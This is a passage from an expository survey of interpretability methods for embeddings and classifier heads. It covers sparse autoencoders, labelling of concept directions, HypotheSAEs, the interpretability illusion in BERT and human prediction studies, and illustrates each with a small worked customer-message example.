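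Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that rotating the space doesn't change the explanation if the kernel depends only on distance. They also report that regions locate concepts more accurately than vectors do, and that TCAR scores agree better with human annotations of which concepts belong to which classes.

### Getting by with fewer labels

Collecting instances for every concept takes a lot of work. *Semantic Geometry of Sentence Embeddings* (Tehenan, 2025) uses only sentences that have a feature, and finds the feature's direction by averaging their embeddings and rescaling the average to length one. This is the best estimate if all embeddings have length one and the embeddings of sentences with the feature scatter symmetrically around a common direction. Directions can also be added. For example, adding the directions for "South America" and "North America" gives one for "America".

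When all embeddings point in roughly the same direction, a concept's direction computed without counterexamples can fail to separate the concept from everything else. If we scale B, C and F to length one and average them, the "delivery" direction is about (0.93, 0.36). E ("Refund my card") has a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with it, higher than B's or C's. This is because the average includes what all the shop's messages share, whereas a classifier is trained on the differences between the examples and the counterexamples.

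Another option is to label a few instances and copy the labels to similar ones. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, do this for parts of images, such as a bird's beak or wings. They use a network's internal features to match each image to similar annotated ones, and transfer 84% of the labels correctly on average. They then find small sets of parts sufficient for the classifier to recognise each image, and greedily choose the sets that cover the most images. Their explanations are global but don't use directions, and they point out that the same explanation may fit several classes.

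### Learning directions without labels

People can only label instances of concepts they have already thought of. Sparse methods instead assume that each embedding is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and try to recover that list.

In *Decoding The Thought Vector* (2016), Goh did this for an autoencoder of faces. He used the k-SVD algorithm, which alternates between choosing a few directions for each embedding and adjusting the directions to fit. A second algorithm then expresses any new embedding in terms of the learned directions. Goh also applied the idea to an image captioning system. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues, 2018) extended it to sentences from film dialogues and image descriptions. The sparse dimensions were easier to interpret than the original ones, according to the paper's automatic measure, which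 is based on topic coherence.

In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) trained a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings. In a large test, people found its dimensions much more interpretable than those of the original embeddings. An autoencoder learns a fixed formula for the scores, so unlike k-SVD, it doesn't need a new search for each new embedding.

The autoencoder computes a list of scores h from the embedding u and then reconstructs the embedding as û:

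h = ReLU(W_e u + b_e), û = W_d h + b_d.

Each column of W_d is a direction, and h contains one score for each. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual loss:

loss = ‖u − û‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the scores, which are never negative, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer directions active but makes the reconstruction worse.

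Suppose the shop's autoencoder has learned the directions (5, 1) and (1, 1), which we won't rescale, for simplicity. Messages like D score highest on the first direction and messages like C on the second, so we might name the directions "wrong charge" and "question about a delivery". F is the sum of half of each direction, so its scores are 0.5 and 0.5. An autoencoder with room for more directions might also learn (3, 1) and represent F by that direction alone, which is called feature splitting.

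The penalty also makes scores too small. If an embedding is a direction of length one multiplied by a, the loss from giving that direction a score of h is (a − h)² + λh, which is lowest at h = a − λ/2 instead of h = a. To avoid this, many autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k highest scores.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used this version on embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. They added a loss term that trained directions that had stopped being active to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. At the end of training, every direction was active for at least one abstract.

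### Naming the directions

O'Neill and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o the five abstracts with the highest scores on a direction and some random abstracts with a score of zero. GPT-4o proposed a name for what only the first group had in common. They then gave a second model the name and six other abstracts, three of which activated the direction. For each abstract, the second model gave a score from −1 to 1 for its confidence that the abstract activated the direction.

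Depending on the autoencoder, the median correlation between these ratings and the truth was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science. Autoencoders with more directions, or more active ones per abstract, had lower correlations, probably because their directions were more specific and harder to name.

The test is useful because it uses new abstracts, but it's easy to pass. In the smallest of the three main autoencoders, 16 of 3,072 directions are active at a time, so an average direction is active for only about one abstract in 190. Three random abstracts where it's inactive will usually be about unrelated subjects, so the name "galaxies" could pass even if the direction responds only to spiral galaxies. Using abstracts about other kinds of galaxy would make the test harder.

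Names can also be too vague. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses named directions to compare how language models answer. One useful description is that Grok-4 asks for more context far more often than GPT-5. Another refers to explanatory text with punctuation at the end of a sentence, phrase or code block, a description that fits almost any explanatory text.

### HypotheSAEs

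Named directions can also show what in a text predicts an outcome, such as whether a headline attracts clicks. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced a method for this called HypotheSAEs:

1. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of the texts.
2. It uses Lasso to predict the outcome from the scores, and adjusts the penalty until exactly H directions have non-zero weights.
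3. For each of these directions, GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate it strongly with ten that activate it weakly, and proposes a concept that separates them. It does this three times.
4. A cheaper model checks 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts for each proposed concept, and the method keeps the proposal that separates them best.

The comparison texts all activate the direction at least a little, which makes this a harder test than using random texts.

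Larger autoencoders give more specific hypotheses. Movva and colleagues give the example of restaurant reviews, where an autoencoder with 16 directions might have one for any mention of price, while one with 32 might have separate directions for high and low prices. For speeches in Congress, they used 4,096 directions, with 32 active per text.

A direction may predict the outcome well while its name doesn't. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power the name can lose. Let Z be 1 if the direction is active and 0 otherwise, let Ẑ be 1 if the text fits the name, and let Y be an outcome between 0 and 1. The separation score S(Z) is the difference in the average outcome between texts with Z = 1 and texts with Z = 0, ignoring its sign, and S(Ẑ) is the same for the name. Then

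|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]).

Precision is how often the direction is active when the text fits the name, and recall is how often the text fits the name when the direction is active. Suppose a direction is active for 10% of messages, and 80% of those messages go to billing, compared with 30% of the rest. The direction's separation is the difference, 0.5. If the name has 90% precision and recall, its separation can be at most 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 lower, so it is at least 0.39. At 60% precision and recall, the name's separation could be as low as 0.06, and the name may be nearly useless.

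The researchers generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: pairs of headlines with click rates, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches in Congress with the speaker's party. A hypothesis counted as significant if it predicted the outcome on new texts in a regression that included all 20. The table compares HypotheSAEs with three other methods. NLParam names the units of a small network trained to predict the outcome, BERTopic groups the embeddings into topics, and HypoGeniC prompts a language model to propose hypotheses from labeled examples.

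| Method | Significant hypotheses out of 60 | Headlines (AUC) | Reviews (R²) | Speeches (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| NLParam | 24 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| BERTopic | 23 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

HypotheSAEs clearly finds more distinct patterns, but its advantage in prediction is smaller. HypoGeniC predicts ratings slightly better, but partly by using hypotheses that nearly restate the rating, such as disappointment with the overall experience. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with about 15 hours and $70 for NLParam.

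The method also found patterns that earlier studies had missed. An older analysis of the same Congress listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses raised the AUC to 0.74. The phrase "oil companies" was typical of Democrats, but only the corresponding hypothesis showed that they were criticising the companies.

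A hypothesis can be significant without explaining the outcome. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was one of the strongest signs of a Republican speech. Republicans held the majority at the time, and the majority runs the schedule, so the phrase probably reflects procedure more than conviction. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to account for background variables, such as the policy area. The extension is straightforward because the directions stay fixed and only the regression changes.

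*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) learns the directions from a separate collection of texts and then runs statistical tests on many of them in the data of interest. Using different texts for the two steps makes a chance pattern less likely to pass the tests.

To explain a head with HypotheSAEs, we would replace the outcome with the head's output. The hypotheses would then describe which messages the head sends to billing, correctly or not. Movva and colleagues tested only real outcomes, so we don't know how well their names would predict a head's decisions.

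Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are best for discovering unknown concepts and may be less effective for acting on known ones. Several of them developed HypotheSAEs, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it fits the AxBench results in the previous section, where the supervised probe did much better than the standard sparse autoencoder. Collecting messages about refunds is therefore the better way to find out whether a head responds to refunds, while training an autoencoder makes sense when we have no idea what the head responds to.

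### Scores on words

Another way to name directions is to embed the names of concepts. Simhi and Markovitch run each name in a list of concepts through the encoder and replace an embedding with its similarities to the embedded names. LDIR does the same with anchor texts instead of names. The concepts are Wikipedia categories, which form a hierarchy with 37 at the top level, 706 at the next and 3,467 at the one below. To keep the list short, their algorithm starts with the top level and repeatedly adds subcategories of the concept that best matches the user's texts. For the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus", the best matches were "Viruses", "Disease outbreaks" and "Virus taxonomy".

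They then compared random forests trained on the concept scores with ones trained on the original embeddings. The two agreed on 96% of BBC articles but on only 61% of posts from 20 newsgroups. With nearest-neighbour classifiers, agreement rose to 98% and 82%. All the tasks were about topics, because the concept list didn't suit tasks such as judging sentiment. An embedding may encode a customer's anger, but anger won't appear in the explanation unless it is on the list.

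Agreement between classifiers doesn't show that people understand the concepts, so Simhi and Markovitch also ran a test with three graduate students. The students saw only the top three concepts for each document and chose between two classes. The original classifier had misclassified about half of the documents, so a student who always worked out the true class would agree with it only about half the time. Students could do better only if the concepts also reflected what misled the classifier.

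The students' majority vote agreed with the random forest on 85% of AG News articles, 80% of BBC articles and 65% of documents in each of two other datasets. The students voted on at most 20 documents per dataset, so 65% could easily be chance. The first two results are good evidence that the concepts describe the embedding and not just the text.

Similarities can be repetitive, as "Viruses" and "Virus taxonomy" show. A sparse sum has less reason to include both, because the second adds little once the first is there. Templeton (2020), in *Inherently Interpretable Sparse Word Embeddings through Sparse Coding*, rewrote word embeddings as sparse sums of other words' embeddings. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear* (2024) does something similar for images with a method called SpLiCE. CLIP is a pair of encoders that place images and captions in the same space, so the embedding of a word can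 help describe a photograph. If the columns of C are the embeddings of the words on a list, the task is to find weights w that keep

‖u − Cw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

small. This is the sparse autoencoder's loss with the directions fixed in advance. In practice, SpLiCE uses about 10 to 30 words per image.

Because the components are already words, we don't have to name them afterwards, but they may leave some of the embedding unexplained. As with SimplEx, we should report the residual, and other words might fit equally well. A list of words also can't express how the words relate to each other. This may matter less for CLIP, because the SpLiCE paper cites evidence that such models largely ignore word order. It would be a serious loss for an encoder that distinguishes "the shop owes me" from "I owe the shop".

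### Descriptions in sentences

Sentences can express relations that a list of words can't. One could train a language model to describe a raw instance from its embedding. But the model can write a fluent sentence whatever embedding it receives, and might add plausible details that the embedding doesn't contain.

To check such a description against instances, we can show a person the description and several messages and ask which message it describes. The other messages should be close neighbours of the correct one. For example, given "a customer complains about a charge", a person would easily pick F from among A, B and C. If D were also an option, they couldn't tell it from F, because the description leaves out the delivery.

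Opitz and colleagues quote three descriptions of a sentence about a cavalry patrol capturing couriers during the American Civil War. One mentions soldiers stopping an enemy from delivering vital documents, while another mentions only a disrupted exchange of communication in a rural area. A model wrote them from the text, not from an embedding, but they show that a description's usefulness depends on which other sentences it is compared against. Even the vaguer description would probably be enough to pick out the original from random sentences, but it would be much less useful if the other sentences were also about intercepted messages.

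For a text encoder, we can also embed the description. If the description captures the information in the original embedding, its embedding should be closer to the original than those of other messages are, and the head should make the same prediction from both. This test requires no human judgement, but an unreadable string of words could also pass it, so it can't replace the test with people.

### From named directions to a global explanation of a head

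If the head is linear, named directions explain it without further training. Write the embedding as the autoencoder's reconstruction plus an error, u = Σ hⱼdⱼ + b_d + e, where dⱼ is direction j. The head's score is then

wᵀu = Σ hⱼ(wᵀdⱼ) + wᵀb_d + wᵀe.

The head's weight on direction j is wᵀdⱼ, which is the same for every message. In the shop example, this weight is 5 on "wrong charge" and 1 on "question about a delivery". F has half of each, so its score is 2.5 + 0.5 = 3. The last term is the part of the score that no direction explains, and it can't exceed the length of w times the length of e.

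This gives a global explanation, but it has as many weights as there are directions, often thousands. Showing only the largest weights can be misleading, as Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, found. They studied the last layer of image and text classifiers, which is a linear head whose inputs are the units of the layer before. For each network, they trained a replacement head with far fewer non-zero weights. For a numerical target y, they minimise

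(1/2N) Σ (xᵢᵀβ + β₀ − yᵢ)² + λ[(1 − α)½‖β‖² + α‖β‖₁],

where xᵢ holds the inputs for instance i, β the weights and N the number of instances. The last term pushes weights to zero, as in Lasso, and the squared term keeps the others small. Classifiers use the same penalty with a different error term. They chose the sparsest head whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

The table shows the accuracy of both heads with all their inputs and with only the inputs that have the largest weights, ten for images and five for text.

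| Task | Original, all inputs | Sparse, all inputs | Original, top inputs only | Sparse, top inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 74.0% | 72.2% | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| Ten kinds of scene | 83.3% | 77.4% | 83.6% | 77.4% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.5% | 90.4% | 53.1% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 82.5% | 55.4% | 82.3% |

Making the head sparse lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points in three of the four tasks. In the sentiment task, the original head does little better than guessing with only its top five inputs and still reaches 91.3% without them, so a list of its five largest weights would explain almost nothing. The sparse head, by contrast, relies almost entirely on its top five inputs.

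Wong and colleagues showed what an input responds to by taking the instances that activated it most and using LIME to find the words or image patches responsible. They also generated images that activate it strongly. To test whether people could predict the models' decisions from this information, they showed participants five inputs that a head uses for some class, with their weights but without the class name. Participants chose which of three photographs the model would rate as most typical of the class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse head and 36% with the original one, where guessing would give 33%.

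This is stronger evidence than most studies of explanations provide, because people had to predict what the model would do. But the evidence applies to the sparse head, which is a new model. To explain an existing head, we would first have to fit the sparse head to that head's outputs, as with Khorshidi and colleagues' formulas.

A sparse head on embeddings also needs meaningful inputs, because the raw coordinates are arbitrary axes. The scores of named directions would be meaningful inputs, and HypotheSAEs already fits a sparse head on such scores when it selects directions with Lasso.

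Wong and colleagues also found a bias that was hard to see in the original head. One network had learned to treat words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and other researchers had trained a second network to correct this. In the sparse version of the corrected network, such words counted against toxicity instead, making up 43% of the words shown for inputs that lowered the toxicity score. To check this, Wong and colleagues added "christianity" to toxic comments. In the three examples they print, the score fell from just above 0.5 to between 0.45 and 0.49, so the model no longer labeled the comments toxic. The comments were borderline to begin with and the changes were small, but they were in the predicted direction.

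## Do the instances shown explain the model or only the data?

Exemplars, regions and named directions all rely on someone looking at a few instances and working out what they have in common. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) gives the usual reasoning for sparse autoencoders, which is that a direction is strongly associated with a concept if that concept keeps appearing among the images that score highest on the direction. The top images for one direction shared a white throat and black eyes.

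The main objection is that people see a pattern in almost any handful of instances. Even a real pattern may come from the collection of instances and have little to do with the model.

The shop's six messages show how this can happen. Suppose we rank them by their score on a direction and read the top two. On the first coordinate, which the head uses, these are D ("I was charged twice") and E ("Refund my card"). But D and E lie close together at the edge of the data, so they are also the top two on 43% of all possible directions, including some almost at right angles to the first coordinate. A reader would label all of these directions "payment complaints".

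### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the same problem in a real encoder. They used BERT to embed 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and sentences from novels. For each embedding coordinate they picked, which they call a neuron, they read the ten highest-scoring sentences from each dataset.

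For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in one of the Wikipedia sets began with a date and described a historical event, and those in the novels showed characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. Someone who had only one of these datasets would have confidently named the neuron after the pattern in it.

To measure how common this is, two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

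| Ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

At least one annotator saw a pattern in over half of the random sets, so people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. But the annotators agreed far more often on the top sentences, so most of those patterns are real. Random directions produced them as often as neurons did, so they aren't evidence that a direction is special. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

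Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes:

- **The datasets occupy different regions of the embedding space.** A linear classifier could tell from the embeddings which dataset most sentences came from. The top sentences from two datasets therefore come from different neighbourhoods, even when their scores are similar.
- **Similar sentences lie close together.** The top sentences in a dataset often come from the same neighbourhood, so they resemble each other whatever the direction means.
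- **Annotators differ.** One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But the illusion remained after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

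Some directions keep their meaning across datasets. The researchers divided each dataset into five equal groups by score on a neuron and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Chance would produce such a trend for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. The trend appeared for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single dataset and for 1.9% in all four. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce a trend in all four for only about one pair in 13 million, so these directions are real. But most trends that appear in one dataset don't appear in all the others.

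A meaning that holds for only one dataset can still be useful, because a global explanation only has to cover the inputs people intend to use the model on. If the shop's head will only receive this shop's mail, a label that fits this mail is enough, though it may become wrong when the shop opens a branch abroad. Bolukbasi and colleagues used BERT without further training and leave open whether other sentence encoders behave the same way.

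### Can people predict what a network will do?

The studies of SimplEx and GnnXemplar asked people for their opinions, but asking them to predict a network's responses is a better test. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran such a test on an early version of the image network Inception. As in Colin and colleagues' study of single units, participants saw images that strongly activated one part of the network and images that barely did, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

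Participants were right 92% of the time when the examples were real photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images generated to activate the network. This favours anchoring explanations to real instances over the generated images that Livanos and Davidson used for their backbones. With only one photograph, accuracy was 73%, so a single example helps much less than a set. Without examples, participants did little better than guessing. Experts did no better than laypeople.

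*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to 767 units in nine networks. People answered correctly about 80% of the time with real photographs, and newer networks were no easier to understand than the oldest.

These results come from an easy version of the task, in which the two test photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the examples but chose less extreme test photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply even when the strongly activating photograph activated the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs did. With synthetic examples, accuracy fell almost to chance. The units people understood well in the easy version were not reliably those they understood well in the harder one.

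Even the scores on the easy task are too high, because people can rule out one photograph without understanding the unit. Colin and colleagues noticed this shortcut in an earlier study, and Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another. The first network scored higher in Zimmermann and colleagues' results, 83% against 80%, but the second scored further above its new baseline.

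Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two images with a clicking task. Participants studied nine images that scored highly on a sparse autoencoder's direction, with heatmaps and a synthetic image, and then clicked where they thought the direction would respond in a new photograph. The median scores for six image encoders ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance. Other participants described the direction in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, the encoder with the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between descriptions. Readers' confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have understood a direction.

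The directions in this study mattered to a linear head that the researchers had trained on each encoder, but participants predicted the directions' responses rather than the head's outputs. Participants in Wong and colleagues' study did predict a model's outputs, and people could try to predict those of the shop's head after reading its exemplars. This test would need many messages that the head gets wrong, as in Simhi and Markovitch's study, because otherwise people can succeed by solving the task themselves.

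### A label that fits the top ten

Labels have the same weakness as the easy version of the photograph task. Suppose the shop collects 1,000 messages and ranks them by the head's score. The top 300 go to billing. All of the top ten complain about a double charge, so a reader labels high scores "double charge", but "payment problem" would fit those ten just as well.

| Rank by score | Messages | Fit "double charge" | Fit "payment problem" | Head's output |
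|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | billing |
| 11–100 | 90 | 45 | 88 | billing |
| 101–300 | 200 | 20 | 180 | billing |
| 301–1,000 | 700 | 7 | 35 | not billing |

"Double charge" fits only 10% of the messages in the middle of the range (ranks 101 to 300), although the head sends all of them to billing. It fits 25% of all billing messages, while "payment problem" fits 93%.

A common test would not reveal this. If we test the labels on the top ten messages and ten random ones from the bottom 700, "double charge" is right 99.5% of the time on average and "payment problem" 97.5%, so the worse label scores slightly higher. If we instead draw equal numbers at random from the top 300 and the bottom 700, "double charge" is right 62% of the time and "payment problem" 94%.

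### Scoring labels automatically

Testing thousands of labels on people would be too expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. In *simulation scoring*, the language model uses only the label to predict how strongly each instance activates the direction. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this to images. Their program cuts each image into 16 squares and describes each square in words. A language model writes a label from the descriptions and activations for five of a direction's top ten images, then uses the label to predict the activations for the other five and for five random images.

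To check that the score measures something real, they shuffled the descriptions, and the average score fell from 0.35 to about −0.01. They also had people do the same task for two directions, one that responded to branches and one that responded to water. Across 14 images, the correlation between the program's scores and people's was 0.62. With so few images, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87, so we don't know how well the program can replace human readers.

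This method would also tend to favor labels like "double charge", because the test images are either top images or random ones. Movva and colleagues' comparison with weakly activating texts is stricter.

Chiaburu and colleagues also found that measures one might use instead of a label score are poor substitutes. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, encoder and dataset, all the autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings well, with an R² of at least 0.89, but the average label scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. A direction can therefore help to reconstruct an embedding accurately without meaning anything to a person.

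### Wider samples, near misses and leftovers

Supporters of explanation by instances can reply that these problems come from showing only the few instances with the highest scores. The simplest remedy is to show instances from the whole range of scores. If a reader saw ten random messages from each of the four rows of the shop's table, the label "double charge" would fit about ten, five, one and none of them, and the reader would look for a better label. Showing the whole range is especially important for a head, because its decisions change in the middle of the range.

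The disadvantage is that messages with middling scores are harder to summarise. A label broad enough to fit them all, such as "complaint", may also fit most of the messages the head sends elsewhere. We should therefore report how many high-scoring messages a label misses and how many low-scoring ones it wrongly includes.

Another remedy is to show near misses, pairs of similar instances that the model treats differently. C ("Where is my delivery?") and F ("I was charged for a delivery that never came") are both about a missing delivery, but only F goes to billing. This suggests that the charge makes the difference. But C is also a question and F is a statement, so a reader needs several such pairs to tell which difference matters.

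In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on near misses, which are pairs of images with similar embeddings but very different scores on a direction. They chose five pairs for each of 1,000 directions, gave a language model an explanation of the direction, and asked it which image in each pair scored higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the language model's accuracy for the encoder DINOv3 on photographs of birds, cars and everyday objects.

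| Explanation | Birds | Cars | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written label | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and altered images | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-scoring images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The top images worked better than the label the same language model wrote from them, so a written label loses some of what the instances show. Adding low-scoring images helped most, and Borowski and colleagues found that such images help people too. But even with the best explanations, the answers for about a quarter of the pairs were wrong, and Gu and colleagues did not test the explanations with people.

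The last remedy is to report which instances the explanation leaves out. "Double charge" leaves 225 of the 300 billing messages unexplained, and reporting that number would have revealed the problem at once. For a set of exemplars, a large enough radius always brings the number of uncovered instances to zero, so the report also has to give the radius and the share of covered instances that get the same prediction as their exemplar.

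### Changing the embedding or the message

All the tests so far, except the altered images, look for associations between instances and the model's responses. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes associations from interventions, in which researchers change something and observe the effect.

We can intervene on an embedding by moving it. If we move C two units along the first coordinate, from (1, 1) to (3, 1), it lands on F's position and the head sends it to billing. For a linear head with weights w, moving an embedding a distance t along a direction d of length one changes the score by t·wᵀd. This shows that the head uses the direction, but not what the direction means, because the result would be the same whatever label we gave it. A large move can also produce a vector that the encoder never outputs, which was also a problem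 when LIME varied the coordinates.

To test the label, we have to change the messages, for example by adding "I was charged" to many delivery questions and embedding them again. If this raises their scores on the direction more than adding other phrases of similar length does, the label describes something the encoder responds to.

Gu and colleagues went the other way, from a changed embedding back to an image. They multiplied an image's score on one direction by a factor γ and changed the embedding h accordingly:

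h′ = h + (γ − 1)zd,

where z is the original score. A decoder then turned the changed embeddings of the image's patches into a new image. This could separate two directions whose top images were nearly identical. The altered images showed that one direction controlled whether a pattern was present and the other controlled how dense it was.

In the table above, adding altered images to the top images raised accuracy by one or two points for birds and cars but lowered it by three for objects. Altered images can help with fine distinctions, but they depend on the decoder, and any detail it often adds could be mistaken for part of the direction's meaning.

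In 2023, Makelov and colleagues claimed that changing only the part of a hidden-layer activation that lies in a chosen subspace can itself create interpretability illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. This dispute doesn't affect a linear head, because its formula gives the exact effect of every change to the embedding.

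### Would a random network look as meaningful?

If an explanation describes what a network learned, it should get worse when we replace the network with a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, and had a language model label the directions the autoencoders found. To score a label, they marked words in a text and asked the language model whether the direction was active on those words.

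In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. Scores fell nearly to chance only when every word got a new random vector each time it appeared.

The labels for the random networks are accurate. A random network still turns the same word into the same vector, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "refund". But that label describes the text, not anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found that directions in random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while those in trained networks responded to a wider variety of words in later layers. High label scores alone don't reveal this difference.

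*SAEBench* (2025) reports a similar comparison between a trained model and a random one. Label scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, but the two models differed clearly on tests that used the directions to predict known properties of texts. Even so, classifiers were right 84% of the time using the random model's full activations, compared with 94% using the trained model's, so much of the information they needed was already in the text.

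The same concern applies to exemplars. An untrained encoder that averages a fixed random vector for each word would still tend to place messages that share many words close together, so its exemplars might look sensible.

### Encoder, head or arrangement?

A test can only tell us about a part of the system if changing that part could change the result.

| Test | What it mainly checks |
|---|---|
| Predict which new instances score highly on a direction | The encoder, on similar data |
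| Repeat the test on another dataset | Whether the meaning depends on the dataset |
| Compare with a random encoder | What the encoder learned |
| Edit the raw instance and embed it again | The encoder |
| Predict the head's output for new raw instances | The encoder and head together |
| Move the embedding | The head |
| Compare with random heads | The head |
| Measure how many instances the exemplars cover | The arrangement of the data |

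One can choose another dataset that is likely to prove the explanation wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat an explanation's success on new data as a separate virtue from fitting the data available when someone wrote it. For the shop, mail about subscriptions might be useful, because a payment question there might not contain the word "charge".

Testing an explanation with a random head is easy because the encoder and the embeddings stay the same. Davidson and colleagues' exemplars would not change, because they depend only on distances between embeddings, so they can't by themselves explain a head. A cover built separately for each predicted class does depend on the head.

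Even an explanation that depends on the head can fit a very different head. With A ("My parcel never arrived") and D as labelled exemplars, giving each message the label of its nearest exemplar reproduces all six of the head's decisions. Suppose another head ignores the first coordinate and sends a message to billing if the second exceeds 0.5. Its direction is at right angles to the first head's, but the same explanation reproduces all of its six decisions except the one for C. When data form clear groups, high fidelity is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has captured a particular head, unless we also report how well the explanation fits random heads.
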